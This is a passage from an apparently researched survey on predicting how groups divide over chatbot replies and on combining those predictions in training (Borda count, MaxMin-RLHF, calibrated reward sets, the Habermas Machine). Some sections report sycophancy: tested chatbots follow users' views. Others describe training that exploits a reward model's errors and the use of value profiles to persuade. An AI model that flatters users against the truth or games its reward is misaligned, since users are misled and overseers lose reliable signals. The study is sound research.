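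People who agree to personalised advice may not have agreed to other uses of the same profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that people are likely to find responses matched to their values more persuasive, so a campaign or an advertiser could use the profile to influence them. They believe no change to the method can remove this risk, because it comes from the same ability that makes the advice fit. They propose telling users when a system has tailored content to their values.

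## Predicting how a group divides

A developer who has to choose one default reply for the grieving user may need to know only how many people would welcome each reply and how many would object, not what any particular user values.

### Three routes to the spread

Researchers can predict the spread of answers directly. They collect many ratings of each item, calculate the share of raters who gave each answer, and train a model to predict those shares from the text. The method needs no information about the raters, but it needs many of them per item because a share measured on ten people is very imprecise. Sorensen and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show which raters disagree or why.

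Another method is to predict each person's judgement as a probability and average the probabilities, as *Jury Learning* does with its jurors' scores. The raters don't need to have judged the same items, and the same predictions can be averaged over any subgroup to show how it divides. The method requires information about each person (or at least a shared value profile for each cluster of people), and the people must resemble the population. As with the jury verdicts, averaging does not remove errors that affect everyone's predictions.

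The cheapest method is to ask a language model for the distribution, which requires no ratings. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) contrasts telling the model to answer a poll question as a member of a demographic group with asking for the whole group's percentages in a single request. In the offensiveness study by Wang and colleagues, asking for the share gave smaller errors than averaging predictions for individual profiles. However, it is hard to know where the model's numbers come from. The paper on Americans' responses acknowledges that its language model may have seen published summaries of the survey it was predicting. A model can't rely on remembered poll results when predicting how people will judge a new chatbot response.

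Predicting each question's shares separately also loses the connections between answers. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) gives the example of a survey in which half of the respondents are satisfied and half are happy. These could be the same people, or only half of the satisfied people could be happy. A simulator can match both shares and still get the overlap wrong. The paper's remedy is to train a second language model on complete questionnaires, have it generate whole sets of answers, and adjust those sets to fit the predicted shares. For a chatbot developer, the connections show whether one group of users dislikes every reply or different users each dislike a few.

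### Adding probabilities or counting likeliest answers

Suppose a model predicts that each of ten people has a 0.6 probability of approving a reply. Adding the probabilities gives six expected approvals, or 60%. Counting each person's more likely answer gives ten approvals, or 100%, because everyone is more likely to approve than not. If the probabilities are well calibrated, 60% is the right forecast.

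The two calculations give similar results when the model predicts each person's verdict with a probability close to 0 or 1. If it gives six people a probability of 0.9 and four people 0.1, adding the probabilities gives 58% and counting the most likely verdicts gives 60%. But models with little information about people rarely give probabilities this close to 0 or 1. In the earlier example, where 35% of one group and 45% of another call a response unsafe, everyone's most likely verdict is "safe", so counting would predict that nobody calls it unsafe, although 40% do.

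This mistake is easy to make with prompted models, because they usually return one answer instead of probabilities. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) builds survey distributions by prompting separately for each respondent and asking for "the most likely answer for this respondent". A model that followed this instruction perfectly would still exaggerate majorities. Researchers can avoid the problem by recording the probability of every answer and adding up these probabilities across respondents.

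### When the raters do not match the population

If some groups are over-represented among the raters, researchers can reweight the judgements. Suppose 80 of 100 raters are under 55, but only 60% of the population is. If 30% of the younger raters and 60% of the older ones prefer the religious reply, 36% of all raters prefer it. Counting each younger rater as 0.75 of a person and each older rater as 2 matches the population's age balance and raises the share to 42%.

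Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The usual formula for the effective number of raters divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 80 here. If only five of the 100 raters were over 55, each would have to count eight times, and the effective number would fall to about 28. Researchers can apply the same population weights to a model's predictions for each group, but those predictions are also least reliable for groups with few raters. Wu and Bodhwani stress that the groups must not overlap, since a Catholic over 55 would count twice in a sum over "Catholics" and "people over 55".

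### A group's average is not each member's view

On a scale from 1 to 5, a group averages 3 if half its members choose 1 and half choose 5, so describing the group as neutral would be wrong about every member.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, found an Anthropic language model making a similar mistake. They asked it how someone from Russia would answer a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. In the survey, about 31% of Russians called it unacceptable and 42.1% acceptable. The model wrote that Russians tend to hold conservative views on sexuality. Even if they are more conservative than people in some other countries, a typical Russian wouldn't necessarily choose the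 conservative answer.

### Distances between two spreads

To score a predicted spread, researchers measure its distance from the real one. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares, which equals the share of people a model has put in the wrong place. Wasserstein distance also counts how far those people would have to move along the scale. Suppose raters say how appropriate the religious reply is, and two models each misplace 20% of them:

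| | Very | Fairly | Not very | Not at all | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real raters | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | | |
| Model 1 | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Model 1 moved people one step, from "very" to "fairly", while model 2 moved them three steps, to "not at all". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses Wasserstein distance because it counts these steps, and divides it by the largest possible value. Here that value is 3, which gives 0.07 for model 1 and 0.20 for model 2. The measure assumes that all steps are equally large and can't handle answers without an order, such as "refused", which the paper scores separately. Durmus and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon distance, which, like total variation, ignores the order of the answers.

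Even a perfect model will not score zero, because the real shares come from a sample. If 60% of a population would approve a reply, sampling alone produces an average total variation distance of 0.12 with ten raters and about 0.04 with 104. A perfect model could therefore score 0.12 on a dataset with ten raters per reply, but the same score could be poor on one with 104.

### Standard reward models and the Borda count

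A standard reward model gives each response only one score, even when the group is divided. *Distributional Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, proves that training such a model implicitly combines people's preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its average probability of being preferred to the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any response any score.

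The results of this rule can be surprising. Suppose ten people compare the secular reply (A), the religious reply (B) and a clumsily worded version of the religious reply (C). Six people rank them A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. These are the shares of people who prefer the reply in each row:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (secular) | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
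| B (religious) | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C (clumsy religious) | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.2 |

B has the highest Borda count, although six of the ten people prefer A to B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives B a 58% chance of beating A. Without C in the data, it would give A a 60% chance of beating B. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, therefore reverses the order of A and B. So the reply a reward model favours can depend on which other replies the developers included.

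Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, which is a well-known weakness of the Borda count. If the six people who prefer A claimed to like C better than B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

The Borda count also differs from maximising average benefit. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users are well-off and lose 1 point of utility from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10 points. The average gain is 1.2 points, but most users prefer the answer without the grant, so a reward model trained on their choices scores that answer higher. The paper proves that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how much anyone gains or loses. It also warns that giving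 more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Predicting a spread of scores

The paper's alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, each response has a normal distribution of scores with mean m and standard deviation s, and the model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

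where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts m and s to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

A model can find signs of disagreement without knowing who made each choice. Suppose a weak reply has a mean of −2, a strong one has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary reply with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 beats the weak reply 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. A divisive reply with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 beats the weak reply 74% of the time and the strong one 26% of the time. Choices that involve the divisive reply depend less on the quality of its competitor, and the model accounts for this by giving the divisive reply a larger standard deviation.

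Careless choices widen the spread just as conflicting values do. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous choices on a single question cannot separate lasting disagreement from random choices. Distributional preference learning can infer more only by comparing many pairs and assuming a shape for the distribution of scores. The formula also treats the scores of two replies as independent. In the example with three replies, A's supporters and opponents disagree about both B and C. If the model gives both wide spreads, its prediction for that pair moves towards 50%, even though everyone prefers B to C.

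The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain, so a lower value suggests more hidden disagreement. In the version of the method that uses normal distributions, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. In the version that uses fixed score levels, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The method clearly detected the mixture, but r² is useful only for comparisons within a version, because 0.53 was the value for the combined data in the first version and for the harmlessness data alone in the second. The conflict in this test also came from the raters' instructions, and conflicts between people's values may be harder to detect.

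The spreads were also useful for judging individual responses. The researchers tested models on prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. The new model, with fixed score levels, did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked replies by their average score, but 13.4% when it used the bottom 1% of their scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way.

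### From opinion surveys to trained models

Opinion polls are a convenient source of data on how groups divide, because they have thousands of respondents per question and weights that correct for sampling bias. Santurkar and colleagues created OpinionQA from 1,498 American poll questions to compare language models with 60 demographic groups. They measured the opinions of nine models by the probabilities each gave to the answer letters. By default, the models were about as far from the American public on most topics as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Telling a model which group to imitate brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's.

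GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset by Durmus and colleagues, extended this to other countries with 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and parts of Europe and South America. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages. The model was also far too confident on some questions. It assigned a 1.35% probability to the view that a strong economy matters more than a good democracy, which 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians had chosen.

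More recent work trains models on survey results instead of relying on prompts. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, used 3,229 poll questions that were not in OpinionQA and the answers of 22 American groups. The training penalised a model most for giving a low probability to an answer that many members of a group had chosen. These are the average Wasserstein distances on OpinionQA:

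| | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 2 (13B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| After training on surveys | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

Giving every answer the same probability produces a distance of 0.178, so prompting the smaller Llama 2 model barely helped. Resampling the human respondents produces a distance of 0.031, roughly the best possible. Suh and colleagues report reductions of 32–46%, but the figures in their table imply 32–40%. The gains were about as large on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

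The gains also carried over to new groups. For the smaller Llama 2 model, training closed 47% of the gap between prompting and the human limit for the 22 groups in the training data, and about 45% for four age groups that were not in it. However, only the age labels were new, since respondents over 65, for example, also appeared in the training data as college graduates. When the researchers named the wrong level of education, the model's predictions got worse, and more so the further that level was from the right one, so the model had not simply moved closer to Americans in general. Suh and colleagues left combinations of attributes and changes of opinion over time as open questions.

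Smaller amounts of data can correct overconfidence. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four small models on three surveys, and after about 3,000 examples, the median diversity of their answers was within 10% of the human level in every case. But diversity alone is a weak test, because a model that predicts a 40–60 split where the real one is 60–40 has exactly the right diversity. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that training on a small pilot survey about COVID-19 misinformation worked fairly well overall, but less well for some parts of the sample.

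### What carries over to new questions

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a Llama 3.2 model with only 1 billion parameters on 70% of the OpinionQA questions to match the American public's answers. On questions outside the training data, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 after.

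More than half of this gain may have little to do with learning people's opinions. Adjusting only the model's temperature, with one setting for all questions, reduced the distance to 0.17. Temperature changes how concentrated the answers are but not which answer is most likely. Jo also divided the questions at random, so the test questions often covered the same subjects as the training questions.

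In a stricter experiment, Jo trained the model on one of eight topics and tested it on the others. Predictions improved for almost every combination of training and test topic. Jo concludes that generalisation depends on how closely the topics are related. The largest gains, such as those from training on politics and testing on trust in institutions, support this. The widespread smaller gains could also come from the model learning to be less confident about everything. Jo didn't test new demographic groups, so the evidence on those comes from Suh and colleagues.

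Jo's second dataset came from *Family Feud*, an American game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." The model had to produce answers instead of choosing from a list. Training on 10% of the questions reduced the average total variation distance on new questions from 0.74 to 0.67, but the predictions were still poor. Matching a spread of free-text answers is evidently much harder than matching a spread over four or five options.

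Training also had side effects. The model trained on OpinionQA did worse on a general-knowledge test, while the one trained on *Family Feud* did better. But the *Family Feud* model often stopped before the end of a story or left out the punchline of a joke. Jo describes this as a loss of creativity, though the model may simply have learned to give short answers. These results come from one very small model and may not apply to larger ones.

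### Combining models of communities

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) predicts how a population's answers divide by combining several models. The researchers trained six small language models, one for each community, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each small model writes a comment on a question. A larger model reads each comment separately and gives a probability for each answer. The system averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population. If three communities make up 30%, 40% and 30% of the population and their comments lead to approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the predicted approval is 53%. Developers can add a community without retraining the larger model.

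On GlobalOpinionQA, the method reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance by 14.9% on average. The improvement was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), which is unsurprising for models trained mostly on American sources. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7% on average, and adding one trained on descriptions of Asian culture reduced it by 5.2% for Japan and India.

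The method depends on each community model representing its community, which Jo calls a strong assumption that is difficult to test. The weights are also hard to set, because readers of left-leaning news and users of left-leaning forums overlap, and nobody knows what share of a population each represents. When Suh and colleagues tried the method on OpinionQA, it picked the most popular answer more often than simple prompting did (an error rate of 55.6% versus 72.7%). But its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, worse than the 0.178 for giving all answers equal probability. They attribute this partly to the larger model's tendency to put nearly all its probability on one answer. A weighted sum can't restore the disagreement within a community if that community's distribution leaves it out.

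### From opinions to judgements of AI outputs

Models that predict answers to opinion questions well are most likely to also work for AI responses that take a position on a public issue and that people judge mainly by whether they agree. For example, if a chatbot argues for stricter immigration rules, a model trained on surveys can give a reasonable first estimate of how many people will object.

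Transfer is less likely when people judge a reply by its length, accuracy or tone, which surveys don't measure, or when the groups differ little. Suh and colleagues' model learned how survey answers vary with politics and education, but demographic attributes explained very little of the variation in DICES, and choices among everyday replies hardly differed between countries in the YouGov study. A model that applied group differences from surveys to such replies would exaggerate how much the groups differ.

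The task also differs in form from a poll, which offers everyone the same few answers. The share of people who choose a given reply depends on the other replies available. If a third reply combined secular comfort with a brief mention of prayer, it might take most of its support from either of the original two, and a survey of religious belief would not show which.

Neither Suh and colleagues nor Jo tested their models on judgements of AI outputs, but existing data would allow such a test. Researchers could predict the share of "unsafe" verdicts for each conversation in DICES-350, or the split between replies to the Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people judged, and compare the prediction errors with those expected from sampling alone. A useful baseline would be a model that predicts the same average split for every item, since a survey-trained model that can't beat it hasn't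 learned which responses divide people.

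## Using predicted judgements in training

A value model predicts several scores for each reply, one for each person or group, but RLHF needs a single reward. A developer can combine the scores with an aggregation rule, or use only the score for the person who will read the reply. The second option is personalisation, and the factorised rewards described earlier are one way to obtain that score.

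Either way, training usually maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from their starting values. A small β lets the chatbot follow the reward further. Community Alignment found that training also cannot reward kinds of reply that the chatbot never writes.

Even with more accurate predictions, someone still has to decide whose judgement should count. LaCroix treats this choice as a separate source of misalignment, because a system can perform well and be open to inspection while pursuing one group's goals at the expense of others.

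### Three rules and three outcomes

Suppose 60% of people belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, and a value model predicts perfectly how each group would score three responses from 0 to 10:

| Response | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | Mean | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 |

The mean selects A. The worst-off rule, which uses only the score from the group that rates a response lower, selects B. A third rule, the distributional pluralism described in the first section, gives each response as often as people rank it first, so the chatbot would give A 60% of the time, C 40% of the time, and B never.

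All three rules have drawbacks. The mean leaves 40% of people with a response they score at 1. The worst-off rule lowers the larger group's score by 4 points to raise the smaller group's by 5. Matching first choices gives average scores of 6.0 for group 1 and 4.6 for group 2. Always answering with B would be just as good for group 1 and better for group 2. Matching makes more sense where variety is useful in itself, as in creative writing.

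The outcome also depends on whose judgements are counted. In *Jury Learning*, the user of the system decides who sits on the jury. If group 1 has seven of twelve seats, A has the highest average (6.25, against 6.0 for B). If each group has six seats, B has the highest average (6.0, against 5.5 for A), even though the predictions for each juror are the same. A developer might give extra seats to the people a response affects most, but rating data can't determine how many they should have.

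### Putting people's scores on one scale

The table assumes that a 6 from group 1 means the same as a 6 from group 2. People's choices cannot establish this, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gaps between one person's scores. Adding 10 to all of group 2's scores, making them 11, 16 and 20, would leave every predicted choice unchanged. But the worst-off rule would switch to A, because group 1 would seem worse off whatever the chatbot answered.

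Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't affect which response has the highest mean, but changing the size of the gaps between the scores can. Careful raters produce larger fitted gaps. If group 2's members became more careful and their scores doubled to 2, 12 and 20, B would have the highest mean (8.4, against 8.0 for C and 6.8 for A), although nobody's preferences had changed.

Developers can impose a common scale, for instance by setting everyone's least favourite response to 0 and their favourite to 1. But then someone who hardly cares counts as much as someone who cares a lot. Asking people for scores does not solve this problem, because people use rating scales differently. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay on AI in public debate, adds that rules based on strength of preference encourage people to exaggerate.

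Rules based on rankings don't need the groups' scores to be on a common scale. In the example, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so a majority vote selects A. A standard reward model, which implicitly applies the Borda count, also selects A. But the rankings would be the same whether group 2 scored B at 1.1 or 9.9, so they can't be used to identify B as a good compromise.

### Training for the worst-off group

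*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns the worst-off rule into a training method. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then refits each model to the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The raters assigned to the same model form a group. Throughout the chatbot's training, the method checks which group has the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot towards that group's preferences. Because the average covers many requests, a group could do badly on every question about religion and still not count as the worst off if it did well on recipes.

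The researchers first tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices, using GPT-4 to play raters from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. Its accuracy for the second group fell to 48.8% when that group was half the size of the first, and to 42.0% when it was a tenth of the size. That is worse than guessing, so training a chatbot on this model would often move it away from what the minority wanted.

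They then trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters for three pairs of groups. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the original chatbot on 50 requests. For the second group in each pair, chatbots trained with the worst-off method won 55.6% to 60.0% of comparisons. Chatbots trained with a single reward model, which had learned from ten times as much data from the first group as from the second, won 45.0% to 46.0%. The first group also did slightly better under the worst-off method.

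The method has an unfair advantage in this comparison because it apparently had equal numbers of raters from both groups. Against a single reward model trained on equally balanced data, which is a fairer comparison, the gains were 2 to 8 percentage points for the second group and 1 to 2 for the first. With only 50 requests, the margin of error on each win rate is about 14 points. All six differences favour the worst-off method, but the evidence is weak, and no human judged the answers.

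*MPO* (2025) treats worst-off training as a generalisation of training on a weighted average, with the weights chosen to minimise the combined reward. The two methods can be close in practice. In the A/B/C example, lowering group 1's weight from 60% to 55% is enough to make the mean favour B.

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) propose a compromise between plain averaging and the worst-off rule. Their method changes each group's weight during training according to how well the chatbot has served that group so far. They tested it on opinion-survey data with three models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, in a set-up where groups don't have to pool their preference data. Compared with plain averaging, it improved results for the worst-served group by 28% in the best case. In most set-ups, it also kept overall alignment higher than the worst-off rule did. However, a closer match to survey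 answers does not guarantee that people will prefer the chatbot's replies.

### A set of reward models

Matching first choices requires more than one point of view. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models and gives each one a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one response equals the share of people who prefer it. For the two replies to the grieving user, a model with weight 0.6 could prefer the secular reply and another with weight 0.4 the religious one. The developer would train a separate chatbot on each reward model. Users could see an answer from each chatbot or choose which chatbot to use, or the system could choose one at random according to the weights.

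The method adds one reward model at a time. If the first model prefers the secular reply, the set predicts 100% support for that reply when the real figure is 60%, and the second model is trained to correct that error. The method then readjusts all the weights. It needs several raters per pair, but no information about who they are. Without that information, the models in the set may not correspond to any real group of people, because many different mixtures of views produce the same shares of support.

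Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable even in simple cases, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. The number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four models based on Llama 3 (8B) matched the vote shares on new prompts more closely than is possible with any single model that always backs one side. The gains levelled off at around six models. In one dataset, the votes came from other models' scores rather than from people.

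A model that always picks one side is a weak baseline. On a 60–40 split its squared error is at least 0.16, whereas a single Bradley-Terry model that gives the secular reply a probability of 60% has no error. The real advantage of a set of reward models would be the different chatbots it could be used to train, but the researchers did not train those. They had each reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed.

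The share of people who prefer each response in every pair also doesn't determine how many people put each response first. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts B first. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair still splits evenly, but a third of people put B first. Two reward models, one for each of the first population's rankings, are perfectly calibrated for both populations. But neither model ranks B first, so neither would select the favourite response of a third of the second population.

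### Choosing statements that a group can accept

A system can also use predicted judgements to choose among finished texts, without further training. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, does this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). About five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model writes many possible group statements, and a personal reward model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the top statements. People then rank these statements themselves and criticise the one that ranks highest, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

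The Habermas Machine uses rankings and the Schulze method, a voting rule based on majorities between pairs of options. Earlier work on the system had combined predicted strengths of preference instead. Under the Schulze method, near-copies of a statement don't split its vote. In the previous section's example, adding a clumsy version of the religious reply made the original win the Borda count, but the Schulze method would still choose the secular reply.

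Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six. One person in each group acted as the mediator and was offered a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system outperforms experts.

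The personal predictions seem to matter a good deal. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* reports that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement in tests that removed parts of the system. A reward model trained on this task also did better than a newer, larger language model that was only prompted.

The voting rule does not favour compromise. In a group with three people from group 1 and two from group 2, it would choose A over B, so any balance has to come from the statements and people's criticisms. The researchers estimated, using a numerical summary of each text's position, that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, the same as the minority's average share of the group. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. However, outside readers' judgements of the system's and the human mediators' statements did not differ significantly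 on how fairly they summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of people on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points in the main experiments, but did not change when people only read each other's opinions. Positions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. All participants lived in Britain, and no discussion group had more than five people.

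People vote on the results, which is an important safeguard because they can reject a statement that the reward model wrongly predicted they would like. A chatbot trained on predicted judgements has no such check unless the developer adds one.

### Varying the raters, the scale and the aggregation

Decisions other than the choice of raters also affect the trained model. Ali and colleagues tested some of them using ratings they had collected on prompts about gender. Each participant had rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies. The researchers fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the outputs. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

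Emotional-awareness scores were 4.9 percentage points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard to all the outputs, and that standard may be closer to some groups' views than to others', so these differences don't show that one group gave better feedback.

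Methods of handling disagreement made a larger difference. These are the changes in toxicity compared with the original models, so a larger reduction is better:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each reply | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

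Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than a majority vote did. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But averaging did almost as well, and an average hides disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 become a 3. The benefit may therefore come mainly from using everyone's rating in some form. The result for requiring full agreement probably also reflects a lack of data, because that method discards the replies raters disagreed on, which were about 85% of the total.

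The training method mattered more than the rating scale. A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198. With toxicity and emotional awareness as joint goals, direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Training with DPO on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, so adding the second goal made the reduction smaller.

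None of these scores measures whether people with different values were happier with the resulting chatbots. A model can become less toxic by one judge's standard while moving further from what some of the raters wanted.

### Combining human labels with predictions

Collecting everyone's judgement on every pair of responses is too expensive, so developers may want to fill the gaps with predictions. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a method that spends a limited budget of human labels on the preferences that an AI predictor captures poorly or that the developer considers most important. The chatbot then learns from both kinds of label with DPO, by minimising

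(1/NM) × [Σ loss(human choice, f) + Σ loss(predicted probability, f)]

Here NM is the total number of judgements, f is the probability that the chatbot's own parameters imply for each choice, and the loss is the log loss used throughout. The first sum covers the judgements that people made, and the second covers all the others. If the predictor gives a 70% chance that someone prefers a response, training pushes f towards 0.7, even if the prediction is wrong.

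Refining the predictions before using them left the average result about the same but improved results for the people the model served worst. An average can therefore hide the harm done by poor predictions.

These training experiments used research models, and none shows that a developer trains a public chatbot on predictions of individual people's judgements. Developers may do so without publishing it, so it is unknown how common the practice is.

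### Training that exploits the predictor's errors

A value model that is accurate on ordinary replies can become misleading once a chatbot is trained to score well on it. Training favours the replies with the highest predicted scores, and some of those scores are high only because the model overestimates how favourably people would judge the replies.

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted score for a group. The replies' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the prediction errors are random. For a group with plenty of data, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the chosen reply will have a predicted score about 2.8 above average and a true score about 2.2 above average. For a group with little data, the errors have a standard deviation of 2, and the predicted score will be about 5.6 above average but the true score only about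 1.1 above, so this group seems to benefit more than the first when it actually benefits less.

This is particularly harmful under the worst-off rule. The group with little data appears to be doing well, so training focuses on the other group, which is actually better served. Shrinking uncertain predictions towards the average, as in *PEBS*, would correct the expected gains to 1.1 and 2.2, and the rule would then pick the group that is actually worse off. But shrinkage does not change which reply scores highest for a group, so the gain for the group with little data stays at 1.1 until the developer collects better data.

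Real errors are often systematic, which makes them worse because averaging the scores doesn't remove them. For example, the reward model in Chakraborty and colleagues' work that predicted only 42% of the minority's choices would still steer a chatbot in the wrong direction. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that language models may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or in other languages. It suggests asking people for more information when predictions are uncertain, and showing them the predictions so they can correct mistakes.

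Developers can also raise β to keep the chatbot close to the original model, although this limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. The most direct test is to ask people from each group to judge the trained chatbot's replies, then compare their judgements with the predictions. Developers can also use these judgements to improve the value model, because they cover the kinds of text the chatbot has started to produce through training.

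### Telling people what they want to hear

Even a perfect prediction of what a user will like can be a poor guide to what a chatbot should write, because people often like to hear that they are right. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) cites earlier evidence that human raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct objection, and that reward models learn the same preference. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth or balance is called sycophancy.

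Some researchers argue that agreeing with users can make a chatbot look more pluralistic than it is. A chatbot that agrees with every user could score well on distributional pluralism because its answers would reflect the whole range of its users' opinions, but each user would see only their own view. They therefore want chatbots to acknowledge the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only for good reasons, not because a user insists.

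They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on questions where values conflict, with samples of 198 and 100. Both models tended to follow the user's view and were poor at revising their positions for good reasons. The researchers call this a small illustration and acknowledge that someone has to decide which reasons count as good. The test covered general-purpose chatbots, so it does not show how much personal reward models would add to the problem. They also cite a more directly relevant benchmark, in which sycophancy was among the main faults of ten leading models at personalised tasks, including cases where agreeing would have harmed the user.

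An AI system can adapt to a user's values without always agreeing with her. If the grieving user is Catholic, a personal reward model can give a higher score to a reply that mentions prayer. If she then asks whether she can stop taking her heart medicine and rely on prayer, the same model may predict that she would like to hear "yes". A developer could first exclude false or dangerous replies, and use the personal score only to choose among the rest. Many users would probably accept this, since PRISM's participants rated factuality as far more important than having an AI system reflect their values.

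This solution works less well for questions without an agreed answer. Users would find a chatbot tiresome if it always challenged their religion or politics, but if it never did, they would have no idea how others see the matter. Halpern and colleagues favour a small number of reward models partly because this limits how closely a chatbot can adapt to one person, but a user could still always pick the model that agrees with them.

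### Judgements that a system should not follow

Some predicted judgements should not influence a chatbot even when they are accurate. If many raters approve of a reply that insults an ethnic minority, a good value model will predict their approval, and the reply may get a high mean predicted rating.

The worst-off rule is no protection, because it can give a very small group a great deal of power. Suppose a third group, with 1% of the population, scores A at 3 and both B and C at 0. The lowest score from any group is now 1 for A and 0 for B and C, so the rule picks A instead of B. It would pick A whether the third group were a persecuted minority or extremists.

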